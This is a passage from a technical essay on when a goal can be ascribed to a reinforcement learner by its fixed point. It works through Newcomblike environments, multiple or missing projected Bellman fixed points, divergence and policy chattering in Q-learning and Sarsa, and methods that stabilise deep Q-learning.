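The name of the algorithm may not be enough to determine the equation. Suppose the programmer makes Q-learning update the entry for the action it chose before the whisky interfered, instead of the action it then took. The effect of the whisky becomes part of how the environment responds to a choice, and Q-learning learns not to drink. The reward, the physical situation and the update formula are the same as before, but the fixed point has moved because a different action goes into the formula. This change works only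 when the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state. It would not work in the simulation task, where the supervisor looks at what the policy would do in other states.

### Environments that respond to the policy

That supervisor reacts to the learner's policy, including actions the learner has not taken. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study the general case, in which both the rewards and the next state can depend on the policy as well as on the action. One of their examples is a self-driving car. In an experiment where the car chose at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, other drivers would treat it the same either way, and careful driving might earn more reward. But if people learn that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often, and careful driving then earns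 less than it did in the experiment.

Bell and colleagues use ratifiability, a concept from decision theory, to describe where learning can end in such environments. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as any alternative, given that the learner follows that policy. To check this, we hold the policy and the environment's response to it fixed and compare the values of individual actions.

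They prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the learner keeps visiting. The theorem assumes that the learner becomes greedy in the long run and that its values become correct whenever its policy settles. Suppose the policy settles while some action is worse than the best one by d. Because the learner's values become correct, they eventually differ by at least d/2 between the two actions. As the learner becomes greedy, its probability of taking the worse action shrinks to zero, so that action is not part of the final policy.

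Newcomb's problem, the thought experiment that gives these environments their name, shows how such a policy can fall short of the best one. A person may take one closed box, or take both that box and a second one that visibly contains a smaller sum. Someone who can predict the person's policy has filled the closed box only if they expect the person to leave the second box behind. In Bell and colleagues' version, let p be the probability that the learner's policy takes one box. The closed box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the second box always contains 5. The average rewards are

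one box: 10p  
both boxes: 10p + 5

Taking both boxes gives 5 more reward than taking one under any policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time. But a policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p. This is highest when p is 1, so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10. The only policy the learner can converge to earns 5.

In an ordinary decision process there is no such gap, because a policy that always takes the highest-valued action according to its own correct values is optimal. The proof relies on improving a policy by changing its actions while the environment stays the same. In Newcomb's problem, changing the policy also changes the reward for each action. At the fixed point, no single action can be improved, but another policy may still earn more. Someone who ascribed the goal of maximising reward to the learner would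 expect it to settle on taking one box, but the theorem rules that out.

The loss can be much larger. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the first action always pays 1 more than the second, but both lose 100(p − ½)², where p is now the probability of taking the first action. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time and earns about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and earns −24.

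Sometimes the ratifiable policy also gets the most reward, as in one version of Death in Damascus. A traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, will be waiting in one of them. In this version, meeting Death in Aleppo is less dangerous than meeting him in Damascus, and the two cities are equally good when the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. This is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues found that a learner that chose actions with probabilities depending smoothly on their values reliably approached this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades out cannot converge to it, because it nearly always takes whichever action currently looks better instead of mixing the two.

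The theorem also doesn't determine the reward of a learner whose policy never converges. Consider an epsilon-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem that averages its past rewards for each action, explores less and less often, and starts by taking one box. Its estimate for one box is about 10. Eventually it takes both boxes by chance, receives 15 and switches. The predictor now leaves the closed box empty, so taking both boxes gives 5. After two such rewards the average for both boxes is 8.33, and the learner goes back to taking one box until its next accidental success. Its policy never converges, but it takes one box nearly all the time and receives close to 10 on average. If the same learner starts by taking both boxes, it finds that one box gives almost nothing, so it stays at the fixed point and receives 5.

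## Counting the fixed points

We can write down a learner's equation without knowing how many sets of estimates satisfy it. Saying "the" fixed point assumes there is exactly one, which is safe for the lookup tables in the examples so far. But a learner may have no fixed point, or several, if it chooses actions greedily and has too few parameters to give every state its own estimate.

### Lookup tables

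When value estimates are stored in a table, the Bellman operator is a contraction, so it has at most one fixed point. A theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 guarantees that this fixed point exists. Each application of the operator changes the estimates by at most γ times as much as the previous one, so the changes add up to a finite total and the estimates approach a limit, which the operator leaves unchanged. This argument applies to TD(0), Q-learning, and Sarsa with a constant rate of epsilon-greedy exploration.

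A learner visits some entries of its table more often than others, but this doesn't move the fixed point as long as it keeps visiting every entry. The expected change to an entry is the gap between the entry and its Bellman target, multiplied by how often the learner visits it, so the expected update is zero only when every gap is zero. The visiting frequencies do affect how fast the learner reaches the fixed point.

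### Sharing parameters between states

Most problems have too many states for a table. The learner may estimate values with a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe a state and action, or it may put states into groups that share one estimate. A Bellman step then usually produces estimates that the learner can't represent. Projection replaces them with the closest estimates the learner can represent, measured by average squared difference, with each state weighted by how often the learner visits it. A projected fixed point is a set of estimates that a Bellman step followed by projection leaves unchanged. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, if no feature is redundant, the projected fixed points of Q-learning are exactly the parameter settings at which its expected update is zero. Fixed-point ascription therefore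 has to use the projected fixed-point equation.

Projection can undo the contraction. Because it minimises an average error, it may increase the error in a rarely visited state to reduce errors elsewhere, and two sets of estimates may end up further apart than they started. The projection also depends on its own results, because the estimates it produces determine the policy, the policy determines how often each state is visited, and those frequencies determine the projection.

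Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* separates these two problems. If states share estimates in groups and the designer fixes the weights in advance, projection only averages within each group. Averaging can't increase the largest difference between two sets of estimates, so the update is still a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. If the weights come from the policy that the estimates produce, there may be no fixed point. Van Roy knew of no documented example of this with grouped states, but one has since been documented.

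### Three examples with five states

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, describe three small problems that differ only in the order of their rewards. Every episode starts in state A. Going left leads through B and then D, and going right leads through C and then E, after which the episode ends. The moves out of A give no reward, and there is no discounting. The total reward is always 2 for going right and 0 for going left. The learner shares one estimate between B and E and another between C and D.

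The learner alternates between two steps. It fits its estimates to the true values under its current policy, weighting each state by how often it visits that state. Then it switches to the greedy policy, which at A means going towards whichever of B and C has the higher estimate. A fixed point is a set of estimates that both steps leave unchanged.

Let ρ be the probability of going right. The learner visits B with probability 1 − ρ and E with probability ρ, so their shared estimate is (1 − ρ) times the value of B plus ρ times the value of E. The shared estimate for C and D is ρ times the value of C plus (1 − ρ) times the value of D. B is always worth 0 and C is always worth 2, because these are the totals for the two paths. D and E are each worth the last reward on their path, and these rewards differ between the examples.

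| Example | Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | Estimate for going left | Estimate for going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1, then 1 | −1, then 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ |
| Two fixed points | 1, then −1 | 3, then −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 |
| Worst case | 1, then −1 | −1, then 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 |

In the oscillating example, going right looks better when 1 + ρ > 3ρ, or ρ < 1/2. A learner that always goes left has ρ = 0 and estimates 0 for left and 1 for right, so it switches to right. Now ρ = 1 and the estimates are 3 for left and 2 for right, so it switches back. Neither policy gives a fixed point, because each makes the other look better.

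In the example with two fixed points, going left looks at least as good as going right when −ρ ≥ 3ρ − 1, or ρ ≤ 1/4. A learner that starts with ρ at 0.2 switches to always going left, and its estimates become 0 for left and −1 for right. A learner that starts with ρ at 0.3 switches to always going right, and its estimates become −1 for left and 2 for right. Neither learner switches again. They have the same rewards and update, but the first earns 0 per episode and the second earns 2.

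In the worst-case example, 3ρ is greater than 3ρ − 1 for every ρ, so every learner ends up going left and earning nothing. There is exactly one fixed point, and its policy is the worse of the two. The learner's estimates for B and D, which are on its chosen path, are exactly right. But it wrongly rates C, which it never visits, at −1 because C shares an estimate with D. Even a learner that starts by always going right and predicts that path perfectly will switch to going left, because B shares an estimate with E and so appears to be worth 3.

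The number of fixed points changes because the policy determines which member of each group supplies the data. Grouping the states is not enough to cause this behaviour. If the weights stayed fixed, the estimates for B and C would not depend on ρ, and each example would have one fixed point.

The results don't depend on fitting the estimates fully before each change of policy. Young and Sutton prove that in these examples, learning from one Bellman step at a time has the same fixed points. They also ran Q-learning 30 times on each example. It settled at two different places in the example with two fixed points, and on the worse policy every time in the worst-case example. (The oscillating example raises the separate question of what a learner does over time when it has nowhere to settle.)

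Small neural networks can behave similarly even if nobody groups the states for them. Young and Sutton trained deep Q-learning on versions of the three problems in which each state had its own range of inputs. Networks with four hidden units learned to perform well on all three. Networks with two hidden units were too small to value every state separately, and in the worst-case example 23 of 30 runs settled on the worse policy. In the example with two fixed points, many of the runs with two hidden units approached the worse one at first, but all of them eventually left it. Young and Sutton don't know whether deep Q-learning can generally escape like this. We can't count a learner's fixed points from the environment and the reward alone, because the number also depends on how the network generalises.

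### Policies that change smoothly

The oscillating example has no fixed point because the greedy policy is discontinuous in ρ. If we plot the ρ that follows one round of learning against the present ρ, a fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal. The greedy graph stays at 1 until ρ reaches 1/2 and then drops to 0, so it jumps over the diagonal. A continuous curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge would have to meet the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of dimensions: a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point.

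*Fixed Points of Approximate Value Iteration and Temporal-Difference Learning* (De Farias and Van Roy, 2000) used this approach to show that fixed points exist for a class of randomised policies. *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) did the same for learners that can't fully observe their state, provided that their action probabilities vary continuously with their estimates. But a continuous function can have more than one fixed point, so neither result shows that there is only one.

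We can see this by giving Young and Sutton's learner a softmax policy, which goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)). Here d is the estimate for going right minus the estimate for going left, and the temperature τ sets how gradually the policy responds to d. In the oscillating example, d is 1 − 2ρ, and ρ = 1/2 is the only fixed point at every temperature. In the example with two fixed points, d is 4ρ − 1. With the softmax policy, this example has three fixed points at a temperature of 0.2, with ρ at about 0.008, 0.17 and almost exactly 1, but only one at a temperature of 2, with ρ at about 0.72.

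Perkins and Precup prove a general version of this last result in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, for a learner that evaluates each policy with Sarsa before changing it. If every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy responds gently enough to the estimates, the learner converges to the same policy from any start. How gentle the response must be depends on the environment, which is usually unknown. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. With ρ at 0.72, Young and Sutton's learner would earn 1.44 per episode on average instead of 2, because its policy responds too gently to its estimates to make full use of them.

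For a long time, nobody knew whether the projected equation for Q-learning has a solution outside special cases. Meyn (2024), in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that it does if the learner uses a weighted sum of features and trains with a form of epsilon-greedy policy whose epsilon is small enough. An earlier paper, Meyn's *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023), gives the bound:

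ε < (1 − γ)² / ((1 − γ)² + γ²)

The bound is about 0.012 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.0001 for 0.99. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner that explores more may still have a solution.

The proof works because a learner that explores very little collects its data with almost the same policy that Q-learning uses to compute its target. As a result, whenever the parameters are large, the average update points towards smaller ones. A small enough step therefore keeps the parameters inside some large convex region. If the training policy is smooth, then by Brouwer's theorem there is a point in that region that the step leaves unchanged. The epsilon-greedy policy is not smooth, so Meyn approximates it with a sequence of smooth policies and takes a limit of their solutions.

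At that limit, two actions may have equal estimates, and the point may be a solution only if the learner mixes those actions in a particular proportion. The oscillating example has such a point at ρ = 1/2, where both estimates are 1.5. The example therefore has one fixed point if the learner may mix tied actions and none otherwise. Young and Sutton's learner breaks ties by a fixed rule, so it can't stay at this point. Meyn also shows that solutions away from such ties are locally stable, but leaves open whether the learner converges.

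### Changing only the rate of exploration

*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example where the number of solutions depends on epsilon. It has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0.5 and −0.78. The learner has a single parameter θ and estimates the actions' values as 0.45θ and 0.79θ, respectively, so the first action looks better only when θ is negative. Epsilon here is the total probability of taking the action with the lower estimate, and both the data and the targets follow the epsilon-greedy policy.

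For any fixed policy, the solution for θ is positive if the learner takes the better-paying action more than about 73 per cent of the time, and negative if it takes it less often. This gives three ranges:

- With epsilon below about 0.27, there is no solution. If θ is negative, the learner takes the better-paying action so often that θ becomes positive. The other action then looks better, and taking it makes θ negative again.
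- With epsilon between about 0.27 and 0.73, there is one solution, with θ negative. The learner prefers the better-paying action but takes the other often enough to keep θ below zero.
- With epsilon above about 0.73, there are two solutions, one on each side of zero.

The last range is artificial because the learner takes the action it rates lower nearly three times out of four. If epsilon were instead the chance of picking at random between the two actions, the learner could never take the lower-rated action more than half the time. There would then be no solution for epsilon below about 0.53 and one solution above it.

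At the single solution, the learner can also rank the actions correctly even though both of its estimates have the wrong sign. With epsilon at 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimates are about −0.45 and −0.79, while the discounted rewards that follow the two actions are about 12.0 and 10.7.

In another of Lim and Lee's examples, more exploration adds a solution that Q-learning can't reach. There is again one state and one parameter, but the estimates for the two actions are 0.5θ and θ, and the discount factor is 0.99. The data come from an epsilon-greedy policy, while the targets assume the greedy one. Suppose the action with the estimate 0.5θ has a reward of −0.78 and the other has a reward of −0.1. A solution with negative θ always exists, and its greedy policy takes the first action, which is the wrong one. Once epsilon exceeds about 0.04, a solution with positive θ also appears,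 and its greedy policy takes the right action.

With epsilon at 0.1, the two solutions are at about −6.8 and 8.3. When θ is positive, its average change per unit of step size is 0.0155θ − 0.129, which is negative below 8.3 and positive above it. A small push above 8.3 therefore makes θ grow without limit, while a small push below makes it fall through zero and settle at −6.8. The solution at 8.3 has the right policy only by accident. It predicts a discounted reward of 8.3 for the better action, although every reward is negative and repeating that action forever is worth −10.

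### Replies open to a defender

A defender of fixed-point ascription could ascribe the whole set of fixed points, so that the learner's goal would be to satisfy its equation in any way it can. Ordinary goals can be like this too. Someone who wants a seat on a train has the same goal whichever seat they find. This reply keeps the goal independent of the learner's history, and we can still work it out in advance, but the goal may predict very little. In Young and Sutton's example with two fixed points, the set includes always going left and always going right, so we can't use it to predict which way the learner will go. In the oscillating example the set is empty, so the learner has no goal, although each path gives the same total reward as before. And when the rewards are 0.5 and −0.78, raising epsilon from 0.26 to 0.28 would give a goal to a learner that had none.

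The defender could instead count only the stable fixed points, as the return test already requires. This removes the solution at 8.3 and, under the softmax policy, the fixed point at ρ = 0.17, which only marks the boundary between the other two. But those two remain, so counting only stable fixed points doesn't always give us a single goal. A stable solution doesn't necessarily have a good policy either. Lim and Lee describe a problem with two states and two parameters that has two solutions even though the training policy never changes. The stable solution's policy has an average reward of about −0.47 per step in the long run, while the unstable solution's policy would average about 0.45.

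Stability also depends on how the learner updates, not just on the equation it solves. Lim and Lee compare Q-learning with approximate value iteration, which solves the same equation but makes a complete Bellman step and projection each time instead of a small correction. In one example the equation has a single solution, and Q-learning converges to it but approximate value iteration does not. In another, approximate value iteration converges to a solution that Q-learning moves away from. If only stable solutions count, two learners with the same equation can have different goals because their updates differ in direction as well as in size. This is awkward for an approach that gave Monte Carlo and TD learners the same goal because they end up with the same table. Excluding unstable solutions is still worthwhile, since a learner would stay at one only if nothing ever disturbed it.

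A defender who wants a single goal can ascribe the fixed point that the learner's starting estimates select. This gives the most precise predictions, but it means that two otherwise identical learners can have different goals because a programmer set their first estimates at random. If the data are noisy, the starting estimates may not determine which fixed point the learner reaches, and we might have to run the learner to find out, which the specification test rules out. A disturbance can also change the fixed point. In the example with two fixed points, if a learner always goes left and a disturbance moves ρ to 0.3, it will end up always going right. If its goal was the fixed point it started with, it has now acquired a new goal, and we can't describe the change as an error that it failed to correct.

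The best of these choices is to treat the set of stable fixed points as the goal, and to use the learner's first estimates only to predict which point it will reach. The goal then depends on how the learner and its environment work, not on those estimates. A defender of this view has to accept that a learner has no goal of this kind if the set is empty, and that its goal does not fully determine its behaviour if the set has several members.

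A designer can avoid the problem by building a learner with exactly one fixed point, but this changes the equation the learner solves. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) applies the Bellman operator many times before each projection. Each application shrinks differences by a factor of γ, so enough applications outweigh any enlargement by the projection and leave exactly one solution. Lim and Lee get the same result by adding a large enough penalty on the size of the parameters. In a lookup table, the penalty acts like a smaller discount factor, so the penalized learner gives less weight to later rewards than the original learner.

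## Checking that the learner reaches a fixed point

A learner may have exactly one fixed point, with every estimate correct there, and still never reach it. It may keep moving away from the point or keep switching between policies. Before we use a fixed point to ascribe a goal to a learner, we have to check whether the learner's updates lead to that point, as well as which equation the point satisfies.

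### Moving away from the right answer

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published the standard example in 1996. It has two states, one parameter and no rewards. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 leads back to itself with probability 0.9, and otherwise the process ends. The discount factor is 0.95. The learner estimates θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. Both true values are zero, so θ = 0 makes both estimates exact. It is also the only fixed point.

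Suppose the learner repeatedly refits its parameter, each time choosing the new value w that best matches the targets computed from the old value θ. The target for state 1 is 0.95 × 2θ, or 1.9θ. The target for state 2 is 0.95 × 0.9 × 2θ, or 1.71θ. If both states have equal weight, w minimises

(w − 1.9θ)² + (2w − 1.71θ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − 1.9θ) + 2(2w − 1.71θ) = 0, or 5w = 5.32θ, so each refit multiplies θ by 1.064. If θ starts at 1, it reaches about 494 after 100 refits, and the learner then predicts a reward of 494 from a state that has never led to any reward.

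*TD Convergence* (Asadi, Sabach and colleagues, 2023) traces the growth to state 1. Raising the estimate for state 1 by 1 raises the estimate for state 2 by 2, which raises the target for state 1 by 1.9, so the target moves further than the estimate. Refitting to state 1 alone would multiply θ by 1.9 each time, while refitting to state 2 alone would multiply it by 0.855. The combined refit shrinks θ only if state 1 has less than about 39 per cent of the weight.

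If the learner instead weights the states by how often the process visits them, it converges. An episode that starts in state 1 visits it once and then visits state 2 ten times on average, so the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. The refit equation becomes 41w = 36.1θ, and each refit multiplies θ by 0.88. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a general version of this result, which says that TD learning with a weighted sum of features converges if the policy is fixed and the states are weighted by how often that policy visits them. The guarantee does not extend to off-policy learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a nearly identical example and says it is not a freak case, whereas Asadi and colleagues observe that learners rarely diverge in practice.

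With equal weights, the average TD update changes θ by 0.16θ per unit of step size, so θ moves away from zero however small the step size is. If the learner had actions to choose between, and estimated each one's value as a fixed multiple of θ, its greedy policy would depend only on the sign of θ. Its estimates could then grow without limit while its policy stayed the same, and someone who watched only its behaviour would see nothing wrong.

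The diverging learner passes two of the four tests for calling a fixed point a goal. We can work out θ = 0 in advance, and we can use it to judge that an estimate of 494 is wrong. But the learner fails the return test, because after any small disturbance it moves further from the fixed point. It also fails the retargeting test. If leaving state 1 gives a reward of 1, the fixed point moves to −3.125, but the learner moves away from that point too. We can't identify a goal from the learner's direction either, because it moves up if it starts above the fixed point and down if it starts below, and the reward only determines where that point is. Under fixed-point ascription, we should say that this learner has no goal.

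This verdict doesn't extend to every learner that diverges. Suppose a state with the estimate θ leads to a state with the estimate −2θ, after which the process ends. There are again no rewards, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learner updates only its estimate for the starting state. A complete refit multiplies θ by −1.8, so the parameter goes from 1 to −1.8 to 3.24. Each correction moves θ towards zero but overshoots. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 0.72 and the learner converges. This learner resembles the machine that steers towards a light and overshoots, and both can reasonably be said to have a goal that they are bad at reaching. By contrast, with equal weights, the learner in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example never moves towards its fixed point.

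### Switching policies without end

Sarsa learns on-policy, so it weights each state by how often its own policy visits that state. While the policy stays the same, the estimates approach that policy's fixed point. But a change in the estimates can change the policy, and the estimates then move toward the new policy's fixed point.

In Young and Sutton's oscillating example, each path looks worse than the other once the learner takes it. Suppose the learner starts with estimates of 1.5 for both paths, goes right, and moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards its value under that policy, which is 3 for left and 2 for right. The estimates become 1.65 and 1.55, so it goes left next. The values under that policy are 0 and 1, so the estimates move to 1.485 and 1.495, and the learner goes right again. It soon alternates between the paths, with the estimate for left swinging between 1.42 and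 1.58 and the estimate for right between 1.47 and 1.53. It earns 1 per episode on average. With a step size of 0.01, the swings are about a tenth as large, but the policy still changes after every episode.

This is chattering, in which the policy keeps switching while the parameters stay in a bounded region. In an example with Sarsa that Geoffrey Gordon described in 1996, the learner first chooses between an upper path with a reward of 2 and a lower path with a reward of 1. It uses one shared estimate for what follows either choice, so both choices have the same target. If the learner mostly takes the upper path, the shared estimate approaches 2 − ε, where ε is now the chance that it takes the other path. If it mostly takes the lower path, the shared estimate approaches 1 + ε. Either way, the estimates for the two choices approach a tie, and random variation in the data determines which is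 higher.

Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, later proved that nothing worse than this can happen to Sarsa with a weighted sum of features, as long as it changes its policy only between episodes. There are finitely many greedy policies, and each one pulls the parameters towards its own fixed point. Outside a large enough sphere, all of these pulls lead inwards, so the parameters may keep changing but can't diverge to infinity. Gordon admits that the sphere is too large to give much reason to think the estimates are useful. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, show how fast a version of Sarsa reaches such a region, and that the region is fairly small when the rewards are small.

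### Joining the policies together

Richard Sutton listed chattering among the open theoretical questions of reinforcement learning in 1999. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) offers a way to predict where learners prone to chattering go. Its analysis treats learning with small steps as continuous motion whose velocity is the expected update, and has three stages.

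They begin by dividing the space of parameters into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region the policy doesn't change, so the expected update has the form b − Aθ, like the average TD(0) update on the three-state ring. If A is positive definite, small enough steps along the expected update always bring the parameters closer to the single point where that update is zero. They call this point the region's landmark. A landmark inside its own region is a stable fixed point. If it lies outside, the learner crosses into another region before reaching it.

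The velocity jumps at the borders, so an ordinary differential equation, which gives one velocity at each point, may have no solution that starts on a border. Gopalan and Thoppe therefore allow any weighted average of the velocities on the two sides of a border. This turns the equation into a differential inclusion, which gives a set of permitted velocities at each point.

In the oscillating example, each of the two regions has its landmark in the other region. The landmark for going right has estimates of 3 for left and 2 for right, which would make the learner go left. Near the border, both velocities therefore point towards it. Once the estimates reach the border, they slide along it until both equal 1.5, where equal shares of the two velocities cancel. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a point a sliding-mode attractor. The greedy learner stays close to this point, but it isn't a fixed point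 because the expected update there is not zero under either policy.

Finally, Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the inclusion accounts for all of the learner's long-run behaviour. If the step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, the parameters almost surely approach a set within which the inclusion's own solutions can circulate forever. The theorem assumes that the learner draws states in the proportions in which its current policy would visit them, and that the parameters stay bounded, which is guaranteed for Sarsa but not for Q-learning. With a lookup table, the largest error always shrinks, so the only such set is the single point Q*. For Gordon's example, they conjecture that shrinking steps would let the estimates settle at a tie between 1 + ε and 2 − ε, while the policy might go on switching.

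### Three runs from one start

Gopalan and Thoppe also ran a simplified deep Q-network (DQN), the standard form of deep Q-learning, on a problem with two states and two actions. Like a full DQN, it sampled its updates from a store of recent experience and computed its targets from an older copy of its parameters, but it used a weighted sum of two features instead of a neural network. One feature was Q*, the optimal values, so the parameters (1, 0) represented them exactly. The starting parameters already gave the optimal greedy policy, and the learner took a random action 5 per cent of the time.

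Three runs began from this start, where the policy was already optimal. One converged to the optimal values, and another settled on a worse policy. In the third, the parameters settled, but the greedy policy kept switching between two policies that were both worse than the optimal one.

The inclusion explains all three outcomes. Two landmarks lie in their own regions, one with the optimal policy and one with a worse one. A sliding-mode attractor lies on the border between two other regions. Chance in the data determines which of the three a run approaches. A fourth point also balances the velocities, but it is unstable, so random variation moves the learner off it. Gopalan and Thoppe don't formally prove that there are no other possibilities, and their theorem covers an idealised sampling scheme, not the DQN variant with its small store of experience. Still, the inclusion matches the outcomes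 closely enough to rule out too few features or too little data as the explanation.

In another example, the only attractor has the worst of the four deterministic policies, so every run ends there. In a third, Q-learning settles on a single policy, while Sarsa, with the same features and rewards, ends up on a border between two policies. The results differ because Sarsa's targets include exploration and Q-learning's do not.

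### Bounded but not settled

For many years, researchers believed that Q-learning with a weighted sum of features might diverge no matter how it explored. Meyn (2024) showed that the projected equation has a solution if the learner explores little enough, and that the parameters stay bounded. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) add a rate in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*. Their learner takes random actions a small fraction of the time and otherwise uses a softmax policy, with a temperature that rises with the size of the parameters. They prove that the average squared size of the parameters is at most a constant plus a term that shrinks to zero, and only the shrinking term depends on the starting point. For a lookup table they prove the stronger result that the error itself shrinks to zero.

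Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that boundedness does not guarantee that a learner finds the optimal policy. Their learner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and its estimates are a weighted sum of two tables. One table holds the optimal values for the real costs, and the other holds the optimal values for an invented set of costs. The invented costs match the real ones for the actions that are best under the invented costs and differ for the rest. A learner that follows the policy that is optimal for the invented costs sees data that fit both sets, and it almost never tries the actions that would distinguish the two. In one state, the neglected action has a real cost of 1.03 and an invented cost of 4.49. Following the wrong policy from that state gives a total discounted cost of 6.56 instead of 2.92.

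Both tables, or points very close to them, are stable solutions. Of ten runs from one start, nine reached the correct table and one reached the wrong one. From a start that Mehta and Meyn deliberately chose, 500 runs split roughly evenly between the two. Choosing actions at random throughout training removes the wrong solution in this example, but more exploration is not a general remedy. Mehta and Meyn also give a one-parameter problem in which a fixed random policy can leave the equation with no solution, or with one that the learner moves away from.

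### Stabilising deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning can diverge because it combines learning from its own estimates, sharing parameters between states, and training on off-policy data. Designers add methods to stabilise it. When we ascribe a goal to the learner, it matters whether a method changes only the learner's path or also its fixed point.

The best-known method is the target network, the frozen copy of the parameters used to compute the targets. As on the three-state ring, freezing a copy does not move the fixed point. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example, with equal weights and a step size of 0.1, θ grows by a factor of 4.9 in 100 steps without a target network, and by a factor of only 1.064 if the copy stays frozen for those 100 steps. θ grows by that smaller factor again with every new copy, so the target network slows the divergence but does not stop it.

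Freezing the copy for longer can even make a convergent learner diverge. In the example with estimates of θ and −2θ, the learner converges with a step size of 0.1 and no target network. Freezing the copy for 10 steps at a time multiplies θ by about −0.82 each round, so the learner still converges. Freezing it for 20 steps at a time multiplies θ by about −1.46 each round, so the learner diverges.

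Lee (2026) explains why in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*. As the copy stays frozen for longer, Q-learning behaves more like approximate value iteration, which refits completely each time. Lee proves that a long enough freeze makes Q-learning converge to an exact solution of the projected equation if complete refits satisfy a stability condition, whichever policies the maximum selects along the way. Neither of the two examples satisfies this condition. In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) similarly conclude that convergence for neural networks depends on fairly mild conditions and on tuning how often the copy changes. Freezing the copy for longer also slows learning because, as Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) point out in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, an older copy gives more stable but more outdated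 targets.

Other methods do not use the copy. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size for each input. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example shows why this can help. The learner there can fail to converge because state 2's feature is twice as large as state 1's. If both features were 1, refitting to state 1 would multiply θ by 0.95 and refitting to state 2 would multiply it by 0.855, so the learner would converge for every choice of weights. (With only this feature, it could no longer tell the states apart, but a wide network has many others.) Gallici and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network converges with layer normalisation and a penalty on large parameters, even when the data are off-policy.

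Their algorithm has no target network and no large store of experience, but it matched the median score of a much more complex form of deep Q-learning across 57 Atari games. Normalisation alone was enough in all their experiments except one, which used a problem built to cause divergence. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) builds on CrossQ, which also drops the target network and instead normalises each signal across a batch of inputs.

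Penalties change the fixed point. Gallici and colleagues warn that a strong penalty pulls it towards zero, and they recommend using as little as possible. Suppose that leaving state 1 in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example gives a reward of 1. With equal weights and a penalty of strength η, the average change in θ per unit of step size is 0.5 + (0.16 − η)θ. Without the penalty, θ moves away from the fixed point at −3.125. With η at 0.2, it converges to 12.5, and with η at 1, to about 0.6. Both penalties make the learner converge, but not to the original equation's fixed point. If we name this learner's goal by its fixed point, we have to include the penalty in the equation.

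These methods have not made deep Q-learning fully reliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, still call its training notoriously unstable and describe a loop that can inflate its estimates. When an action earns a reward, the network also raises its estimate for the same action in similar states, including the next one. That action then tends to supply the maximum in the target, which raises the target. If the learner kept replaying one such transition, its estimate would approach r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the reward r at every step. For the move that earns a reward of 1 in the three-state ring, the estimate would approach 10 instead of 3.69. In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues found that the next action with the highest estimate matched the previous action unusually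 often, as would happen if this loop were at work. A learner caught in the loop can appear to have settled even though its estimates satisfy the equation for one transition repeated forever, not the equation for the whole task.

### Attractors and regions as goals

When a learner approaches something other than a fixed point, a defender of fixed-point ascription could use whatever it does approach to name its goal. This works for the estimates at a sliding-mode attractor. In the oscillating example, we can calculate the attractor in advance, and the learner returns to it after a disturbance. We can also tell when the estimates are wrong, because both should be 1.5 if the learner goes right half the time, as it does in the long run. The attractor is the fixed point that the learner would have if it could mix the two actions, so accepting it as a goal extends the original proposal only slightly.

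However, it tells us little about what the policy aims at. Suppose the last reward on the right-hand path rises from 3 to 4, so that the total reward for going right is 3 instead of 2. The attractor moves from 1.5 to 2 for both estimates, and the learner follows, so it passes the retargeting test. But it still goes right only half the time, so the higher reward has changed its predictions without changing how often it chooses the better path.

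A repeating cycle is a weaker basis for ascribing a goal than a fixed point. Mehta and Meyn note that with two parameters, Q-learning may approach a cycle instead of settling, and that more complicated motion is possible with more parameters. Such a learner may return to its cycle after a disturbance. But it passes through every point on the cycle without staying at any of them, so we can't tell from the cycle which of its estimates are right.

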